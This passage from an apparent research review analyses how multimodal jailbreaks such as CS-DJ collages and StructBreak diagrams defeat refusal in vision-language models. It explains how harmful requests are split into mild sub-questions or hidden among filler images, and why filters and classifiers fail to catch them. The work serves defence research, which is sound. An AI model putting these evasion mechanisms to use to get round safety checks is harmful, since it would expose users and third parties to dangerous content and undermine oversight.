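These measurements do not show whether the loss of attention caused the jailbreaks. Li, Ren and Zhu (2026), in *Seeing No Evil*, tested this for a different attack, one designed to suppress attention to the system prompt and the formatting tokens around it. Working with Qwen-VL, an earlier open model, they left the attacking image unchanged and added a constant $b$ to the attention scores of the system prompt's tokens. If those tokens have a combined share $s$ in a given head, the new share is

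$$s' = \frac{s\,e^{b}}{s\,e^{b} + 1 - s}$$

With the researchers' constant of 2, a share of 6% would rise to about 32%. The attack's success rate fell from 88% to 26%.

This is good evidence that attention to the system prompt can affect refusal, but strengthening the system prompt might make a model more cautious whatever caused the jailbreak. Testing the same change on a jailbreak that leaves this attention intact would help show whether the change reverses the cause of the jailbreak or just makes the model more cautious. The result is also weak evidence about CS-DJ, because its filler pictures were not optimised to suppress attention.

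The content of the system prompt also matters. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5 rely mainly on formatting tokens rather than explicit safety rules. Attention to these tokens may help keep a model in its trained role as an assistant, but losing that attention is different from failing to attend to a rule about harmful requests.

### Lower attention without overload

A persuasive image can also lower a model's attention to harmful words. For MMJailBench, Wang and colleagues compared authorization documents with dangerous scenes and found that Gemma 3 12B attended less to the harmful words when the image was a document. At the last token before the answer, the activations for the two kinds of image diverged in later layers, most sharply at layer 42. At that layer, attention to the visual tokens was also lower with the documents, so attention had not simply shifted from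 the words to the image.

The researchers also calculated the average difference between the activations for documents and those for dangerous scenes, and used it as a direction. In held-out pairs of inputs, the documents moved the activations along this direction in every category of harm, so the pattern is unlikely to have come from a few unusual requests.

Neither kind of picture was a crowded collage, so the lower attention may come from the document making the request look legitimate rather than from clutter. Alternatively, a dangerous scene may raise attention to harmful words by making them more relevant. Comparing both with a neutral picture would help show which one changed the attention. The behavioural difference was small, with a success rate 4.5 points higher for documents than for dangerous scenes across the models in the benchmark's image comparison.

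Training a model to accept images may have a similar effect on attention. *PolyJailbreak* (2025) compared LLaVA with Vicuna, the text-only model on which LLaVA is built. LLaVA gave less attention to system tokens and harmful keywords, and the difference in attention to keywords grew when harmless conversation preceded the request. The comparison does not show that this shift weakened refusal, but it gives another reason harmful words might receive little attention in a multimodal model.

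### What a weak refusal signal can show

Luo and colleagues also measured how closely the activations aligned with a refusal direction. Harmful typed requests had a clearly positive cosine similarity with it, while the similarity for StructBreak inputs stayed near zero, including in layers 20 to 26 of Qwen. The refusal signal was evidently missing, but complexity may not be the reason.

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) reports that when an attack disguised the harmful object in an image, the refusal signal in the late layers of Qwen3-VL-32B nearly collapsed and was far weaker than for images that showed the object openly. This suggests that the model's refusal depended on recognising harmful content in the picture.

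The type of task also makes a difference. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) placed requests on a scale along the refusal direction, with the average harmless request at 0 and the average harmful one at 1. In Qwen3-VL-8B, harmful requests to locate something in a picture lay closer to 0 than matching harmful questions about the picture did. Locating an object doesn't obviously burden the model more than answering a question, so a gap in safety training is a likelier explanation. Further training supports this explanation, as it moved the harmful requests towards 1 and left the harmless ones near 0.

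A weak refusal signal also does not show whether the model detected the harm. *HARC* compared three jailbreaks of text-only models. DAN, a role-play prompt, activated the harmfulness direction but suppressed the refusal direction. PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a request using another model, did the reverse. CodeAttack, which presents a request as code, suppressed both. The StructBreak measurements cover only the refusal direction, so they could fit either a model that failed to detect the harm or one that detected it and answered anyway.

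### A shift in representation

A rival account attributes the model's failure to judge harm correctly to a general effect of images rather than to clutter. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, found that adding an image moves the model's activations in a "safer" direction, so that the model overestimates how safe a harmful request is.

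Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, agree that images shift the model's activations but argue that it still recognises the harm. They object that the earlier account relies on requests whose harmful wording was moved from the text into the image. An image may not clearly convey an abstract harm such as fraud, and changing the text may itself affect the answer.

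Wei and colleagues therefore kept the typed requests plainly harmful. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and two other open models, the activations formed three separate groups: harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered. The researchers defined a "jailbreak direction" $d$ from the averages of the last two groups and measured how far an image moved a request along it:

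$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{answered}} - \mu_{\text{refused}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{answered}} - \mu_{\text{refused}} \rVert}, \qquad s = \left(h_{\text{with image}} - h_{\text{text only}}\right) \cdot d$$

Suppose activations have two entries, and the averages are (1, 2) for refused requests and (3, 2) for answered ones. The direction $d$ is (1, 0). If an image moves a request from (1, 3) to (2.5, 5), the change is (1.5, 2) and the shift $s$ is 1.5. Dividing $s$ by the length of the whole change, 2.5, gives 0.6. This proportion tended to be above 0.3 for harmful requests that the models answered and below 0.1 for harmless requests.

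The direction is calculated from the difference between answered and refused requests, so answered requests will tend to have larger shifts along it almost by definition. The interventions are stronger evidence. When the researchers moved the activations of refused requests along the direction, LLaVA answered 68% to 80% of them. Removing more of the component along this direction made successful jailbreaks progressively rarer. The direction therefore affects refusal, but these experiments do not explain why an image moves the activations along it, and distraction could in principle be one cause.

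The images that produced the largest shifts make this less likely, at least for the attacks in the study. The shift and the success rate both increased as the researchers reduced the noise covering a harmful picture. They also increased with the picture's CLIP similarity to the request, which is the opposite of what CS-DJ's rule for choosing filler assumes.

The evidence that the models recognised the harm is reasonable but incomplete. Many of the harmful answers contained safety warnings, but a model might add a warning only after its answer has made the danger obvious, so the warnings do not prove that it recognised the harm beforehand. The separation between harmful and harmless requests is better evidence because it appears before the answer starts, although it could partly reflect differences in subject matter.

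CS-DJ differs from most of these tests because its typed text is harmless and the questions appear in the image. It is closer to the cases Zou and colleagues had in mind. Measuring the harmfulness and refusal signals for CS-DJ composites, with and without filler, would show whether clutter weakens the model's recognition of harm or only its refusal.

### From open models to closed ones

Outsiders cannot make these measurements in GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. Researchers who apply an attention account to these models have to assume that the models process crowded images much as the open models do. Even the open models differ from one another, since the question tiles attracted extra attention on Qwen but not on Gemma. Photographs made better filler than noise on GPT-4o but far worse filler on Gemma, so Gemma's internal behaviour is a doubtful guide to why photographs help the attack on GPT-4o.

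Competition within one softmax might explain a fall in attention to the system prompt in Qwen, but it cannot explain one in Llama 3.2-Vision. *PolyJailbreak* describes Llama 3.2-Vision as taking in images through separate cross-attention layers inserted between the layers of its language model, so the attention weights on the image and on the system prompt are not shares of the same total. Providers do not disclose enough about most closed-source models to show which design they use.

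An attack that carries over from an open model to a closed one is only weak evidence that the two share a mechanism. The images that Li and colleagues developed on Qwen-VL succeeded 52.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 39.6% on Claude 3.5 and 54.8% on Gemini 1.5. Images from an older method succeeded less than 12% of the time. These models evidently shared some weakness, but the researchers could observe the loss of attention only in open models. The images might have worked on the closed models for another reason, such as similar features in the vision encoders.

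The closed models' answers offer a little more evidence. In Yang and colleagues' printed example for Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model starts by naming the harmful subject of the three questions and describes them as interconnected. GPT-4V also summarises what its three questions have in common before answering them. The clutter did not stop the models from reading and linking the questions in these examples, although Yang and colleagues expected the pictures to make this harder. But the accompanying text had asked for a joint answer, and a few published successes may not be typical. The models may also have identified the subject without judging the request to be harmful.

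Providers could test the attention account directly by measuring attention and refusal signals in their own models for the same questions with and without filler. They could then restore any lost attention and see whether the models refused again.

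## Defences and what they reveal about the cause

If a jailbreak works because the model loses attention, restoring that attention should make the model refuse again. A defence can test such an explanation only if it changes the supposed cause and little else, and it must also leave the model useful. Xu and colleagues point out in their survey that a defence can score well by always giving safe-looking but empty answers, so a drop in attack success is weak evidence unless performance on ordinary requests is also measured.

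### Sharpening attention

Hu and colleagues, who measured attention slipping, also designed a defence against it, called attention sharpening. It sets the softmax temperature $T$ below 1, which widens the gaps between the attention scores. If $s_i$ is the score of prompt token $i$, and $A$ is the total attention on the prompt, the token's new weight is

$$\alpha'_i = A\,\frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

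The prompt as a whole gets as much attention as before, but its highest-scoring tokens get a larger part of it.

Suppose a prompt has only two tokens, one from the harmful request and one from the attack text. If the request's token scores 1 point higher, it gets 73% of the attention on the prompt. Sharpening the attention by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles the gap and raises that share to 88%. But if the attack text's token scores 1 point higher, the same sharpening cuts the request's share from 27% to 12%.

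Sharpening should therefore help most when a request loses attention to a large number of low-scoring tokens. In the earlier example, where 20 harmful tokens score 2 points above 2,000 others, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the harmful tokens' share of attention from 7% to 35%. GCG's string gains attention through higher scores, so sharpening could draw even more attention away from the request.

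Hu and colleagues tested the defence on four open text-only models, using prompts from four kinds of jailbreak that had already succeeded. They chose a temperature for each model. To measure answer quality, they gave each model 805 ordinary instructions and counted how often GPT-4 rated its answer above that of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Attack success with sharpening | Quality without sharpening | Quality with sharpening |
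|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 79.50% | 78.14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 79.13% | 75.96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86.83% | 84.35% |
| Gemma2-9B | 28% | 87.14% | 84.41% |
| Average | 51% | 83.15% | 80.72% |

The defence reduced performance on ordinary tasks only slightly, by about 2.4 percentage points on average. Its benefit is harder to judge because the test set contained only prompts that had already succeeded, so the success rate without the defence was set at 100%. Model outputs are usually partly random, so some of these prompts would probably have failed on a second attempt even without the defence.

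The researchers give two reasons why sharpening might work. If attention concentrates on the request, the model may recognise the harm and refuse. If it concentrates on the attack text, the model may miss the request altogether and write something that is no use to the attacker. (The paper calls these answers "on-topic harmful responses", presumably by mistake, since such answers would be successful jailbreaks.)

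Only the first explanation would support the attention account. In the second, the defence works by taking attention away from the request, which is what the attack was supposed to do. Refusals and irrelevant answers both count as failed attacks, so the fall in the success rate to 51% fits either explanation. Separating the two kinds of response, and measuring attention on the request in each group, would help show which effect caused the fall.

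Hu and colleagues also examined two older defences. SmoothLLM runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt, and Token Highlighter weakens the tokens that seem most important to the jailbreak. As the researchers applied either defence more strongly to GCG prompts, the request regained more attention and the attack succeeded less often. This is consistent with the attention account, but there is another possible explanation. Both defences also damage the attack text, which may then no longer push the model towards compliance, and the request could regain attention as a side effect.

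Token Highlighter did about as well as sharpening, with an average attack success rate of 48% and a quality score of 82.91%, although it does not target attention. SmoothLLM lowered the attack success rate further, to 29%, but quality fell to 66.06%.

A separate test avoided the problem of preselected prompts by running GCG directly against the defended models, so that it could adapt to the sharpening. Average success was 42% without the defence, 34% at a temperature of 0.4 and 23% at 0.2. Most of the improvement came from the weaker models. The rate fell from 63% to 11% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 11% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B. Sharpening evidently makes GCG less effective on some models, though perhaps partly because it hampers the search. GCG relies on gradients, which become very small when the softmax puts nearly all its weight on a few tokens.

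There has been no comparable test of sharpening on collages. Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 4B would be useful to compare, because the question tiles already attract extra attention in Qwen but not in Gemma. If the attention account is right, sharpening should restore more refusals in Qwen than in Gemma.

### Filters for visual density

If dense, complicated pictures caused the jailbreak, a provider might hope to screen them out before they reach the model. Chen and colleagues tested two filters that need little computation, one based on a tile's compressed file size and the other on its entropy, a measure of the variety of its pixel values. They compared 3,756 tiles from CS-DJ composites with matching scenes against 2,817 harmless tiles of the same size. The harmless tiles, which had served as unrelated filler in another version of the attack, included photographs, fliers, party invitations and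 a meme.

A useful filter should rank attack tiles above harmless ones. Given one random tile of each kind, ranking by file size put the attack tile higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking by entropy did so only 42% of the time, because the question tiles are mostly plain background and have little variety. Reversing the entropy ranking would raise this to 58%, which is still poor.

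A file-size filter that caught 80% of the attack tiles also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. Combining the two measures improved the overall ranking slightly, but a filter set to catch 80% of attack tiles then flagged 76% of harmless ones. Such a filter would be unusable in practice. If one tile in a thousand came from an attack, the file-size filter would catch 800 of the 1,000 attack tiles in a million and flag about 669,000 harmless ones.

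This failure shows that CS-DJ's tiles are not unusually dense by these measures, but it does not refute the overload account, since an ordinary picture might still burden a model. A successful filter would not have confirmed the account either, because a filter can recognise an attack by a feature that doesn't help the attack work. For example, a filter that checks whole images for grids of pictures and written questions could catch CS-DJ whether or not the grid weakens refusal, but it would also catch worksheets and catalogues.

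### Asking for the intent first

Another defence is to make the model consider what an image is for before it answers. Luo and colleagues tried this against StructBreak, their attack that uses complex diagrams. In an added system prompt, they told the model to summarise the image's main purpose, judge whether acting on it would be unsafe, and help only if it was clearly safe. They tested the prompt with 20 harmful requests on six models.

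| Model | Success without the prompt | Success with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 65% |
| GPT-5 mini | 85% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 100% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 95% |

Each request here accounts for five percentage points, so even the largest drops amount to five requests and could be chance. But the rate fell for all six models, which suggests a real but partial effect. The test included no harmless images, so whether the prompt impairs ordinary use is unknown. The prompt also included an instruction to refuse when uncertain, so some of the improvement may come from general caution rather than from stating the intent.

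Luo and colleagues attribute the remaining successes to overload, which leaves too little attention for the safety instructions. Their results on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, complicate this explanation, even though that model may have been too weak to follow the diagrams. Its attention to the system prompt also fell to near zero, but the attack succeeded with only 16% of requests.

Disguise is a simpler explanation. StructBreak recasts each request as a legitimate-looking scenario before turning it into a diagram, so a model could read the diagram correctly, summarise the cover story and judge it safe. The model's summaries could help show what went wrong. If a summary included the harmful aim, the model would have recognised it and answered anyway. A fluent summary of the cover story would point to disguise, while a confused or incomplete one would fit overload better. The reported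 success rates do not distinguish between these cases.

### Thirteen defences against CS-DJ

Jia and colleagues tested 13 defences against CS-DJ on GPT-4o. They ran the same defences against other attacks, including one that disguises the text of a request in a single uncluttered image. The last two columns show how often each attack still succeeded.

| Defence | What it does | CS-DJ | Disguised text |
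|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.00% | 56.60% |
| JailGuard | Compares results for altered copies of the input | 3.13% | 56.13% |
| CIDER | Measures shifts in similarity between image and text | 3.20% | 55.47% |
| UniGuard | Alters the input to remove the attack | 3.53% | 49.53% |
| AdaShield-S | Adds a safety prompt | 9.07% | 37.93% |
| DPS | Uses partial views of the image | 10.47% | 42.13% |
| ECSO | Asks again using text only | 13.20% | 27.47% |
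| QGuard | Classifies the input | 18.67% | 0.13% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Classifies the input | 19.07% | 55.60% |
| LlavaGuard | Classifies the input | 21.40% | 56.27% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Classifies the input | 21.60% | 55.67% |
| MLLM-Protector | Checks the answer and rewrites harmful ones | 14.87% | 0.27% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Classifies the answer | 18.40% | 19.93% |
| ShieldLM | Classifies the answer | 21.07% | 56.27% |

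The three best defences against CS-DJ hardly affected the disguised-text attack, so the two attacks evidently have different weak points. CS-DJ seems fragile, perhaps because a small change to the input can stop the model from reading or combining the questions. For example, if UniGuard's changes make the questions harder to read, the attack would fail even if the model were no better at recognising harm.

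These defences might also work by rejecting or degrading collages in general. The comparison covers only harmful requests, so it cannot rule this out. Running the same defences on harmless collages, such as recipe questions among holiday photographs, would show how much they also interfere with ordinary requests.

AdaShield-S is more informative about attention because it works by adding safety instructions. If clutter prevented GPT-4o from attending to such instructions, adding more of them should have made little difference, but the attack's success rate fell by about three fifths. The attention account could still hold if the new prompt redirected attention to the harmful questions, but that would mean the clutter had not used up the model's capacity to follow such a prompt.

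Extra safety training would more directly test the idea that collages defeat refusal because they are unfamiliar. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 with VLGuard, a set of safe and unsafe examples that combine text and images. The success rate of FigStep, which does not split the request, fell from 15.47% to zero. This drop is consistent with a gap in the original safety training. The test was uninformative for CS-DJ, because that attack failed every time on the model even before the fine-tuning.

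### Putting the pieces back together

Transcribing the text in an image removes the visual clutter but leaves the wording of the questions unchanged. If the clutter keeps the model from refusing, the model should refuse when given a plain transcript. If splitting the request into separate questions is responsible, the model may still answer, because each question looks as mild in the transcript as in the collage.

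ECSO comes closest to this test. The model checks its own answer, and if it flags the answer as unsafe, the system replaces the image with a written description and asks for a new answer from text alone. ECSO lowered the success rate of CS-DJ from 23.00% to 13.20%, so more than half of the successes remained. This would fit the earlier finding that typed sub-questions still got past some Qwen3-VL models, though less often than questions in an image. But in some of the remaining successes, the model may not have flagged its answer, so the image would have stayed in place. Transcribing every image, whether or not the model flags its answer, would be a cleaner test.

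A transcript also does not recombine the parts of a split-up request. For the tiramisu request, it would list questions about mascarpone, sponge biscuits and chilling times. A checker would probably pass all three if it considered each separately, but it would identify the dessert if it first worked out what someone could make with all the answers.

Input classifiers could in principle do this, because they can process the whole input before the target model answers. But in Jia and colleagues' test, the four classifiers prevented at most about a fifth of CS-DJ's successes. QGuard stopped almost all of the disguised-text attacks, so its poor result on CS-DJ is not due to a general inability to detect jailbreaks.

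Clutter may distract a classifier as well as the target model. But the sub-questions may look mild to any model that does not combine them, or the classifiers may have had little training on collages. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a classifier the full collage, then the question tiles without filler, then a transcript of the questions, then a one-sentence summary of their joint purpose. Better detection without the filler would support distraction. If the classifier detected the harm only in the summary, the splitting of the request into sub-questions would be the more likely cause.

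Classifiers can do much better on typed jailbreaks. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) compared 15 text-only defences, separately and in combination. They measured the average relative reduction in attack success for five attacks on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. A 50% reduction could therefore mean a fall from 80% to 40%. They measured the relative change in answer quality on three other models.

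| Defence | Where it acts | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reminder | Prompt | 18.1% | −6.7% |
| PromptGuard | Input | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| WildGuard | Input | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| WildGuard | Output | 70.8% | −6.8% |
| Llama Guard | Output | 67.0% | −4.1% |
| Llama Guard and WildGuard | Output | 83.7% | −7.4% |

PromptGuard, an input classifier with only 86 million parameters, cut the attacks' success by three times as much as the safety reminder did and lowered answer quality less. The attacks were typed rather than presented in collages, so these figures don't predict how well it would work against CS-DJ. They show that an input classifier can recognise many disguised requests when it receives them as text.

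### Checking the answer

An output classifier checks the finished answer. If the cooking chatbot writes out a tiramisu recipe, the classifier can find it whether the chatbot overlooked the dessert, was misled by a cover story or failed to connect the questions. The filler pictures are not part of the answer, so they cannot distract a classifier that reads only text. CS-DJ's prompt requests a joint answer, which may also bring together what the attacker had split up.

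An output check therefore does not depend on where the target model's attention went, so its success is not evidence about attention. It could stop a jailbreak that relies on persuasion in the same way.

The three output checks did little against CS-DJ. The best, MLLM-Protector, lowered the success rate from 23.00% to 14.87%, and ShieldLM lowered it only to 21.07%. MLLM-Protector almost eliminated the successes of the disguised-text attack, so it can detect openly harmful answers. It may miss many of CS-DJ's answers because they are milder. Results from an undefended model, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Flash, are consistent with this. CS-DJ succeeded more often there than the disguised-text attack (47.53% against 28.33%), but its answers had a lower average harmfulness score (4.21 out of 10 against 5.64).

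Missing context could also explain the weak results, because a text-only classifier cannot read the questions in the image. General remarks about locks, for instance, look harmless unless they are read alongside a question about how to get into a neighbour's house. A classifier in a real service also lacks the original request, which the judge in an experiment can use for comparison. Giving the classifier a transcript of the image along with the answer would supply some of this context, and asking it to infer the joint purpose of the questions might supply more.

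Adding more checks improves protection but can also lead to more harmless requests being rejected. The most protective combination that Luo and Han recommend has two input classifiers, a safety reminder and three output classifiers. It reduced attack success by 97.4% on the two older models and added about two seconds to each answer. On the newer GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it reduced attack success by 100% and 96.3%, but it rejected 7.6% and 8.0% of 250 harmless prompts that sounded risky. Without the added defences, neither model rejected any of these prompts. A combination of just two input classifiers reduced attack success by 90.4% and 84.8% and rejected only 1.2% of the harmless prompts.
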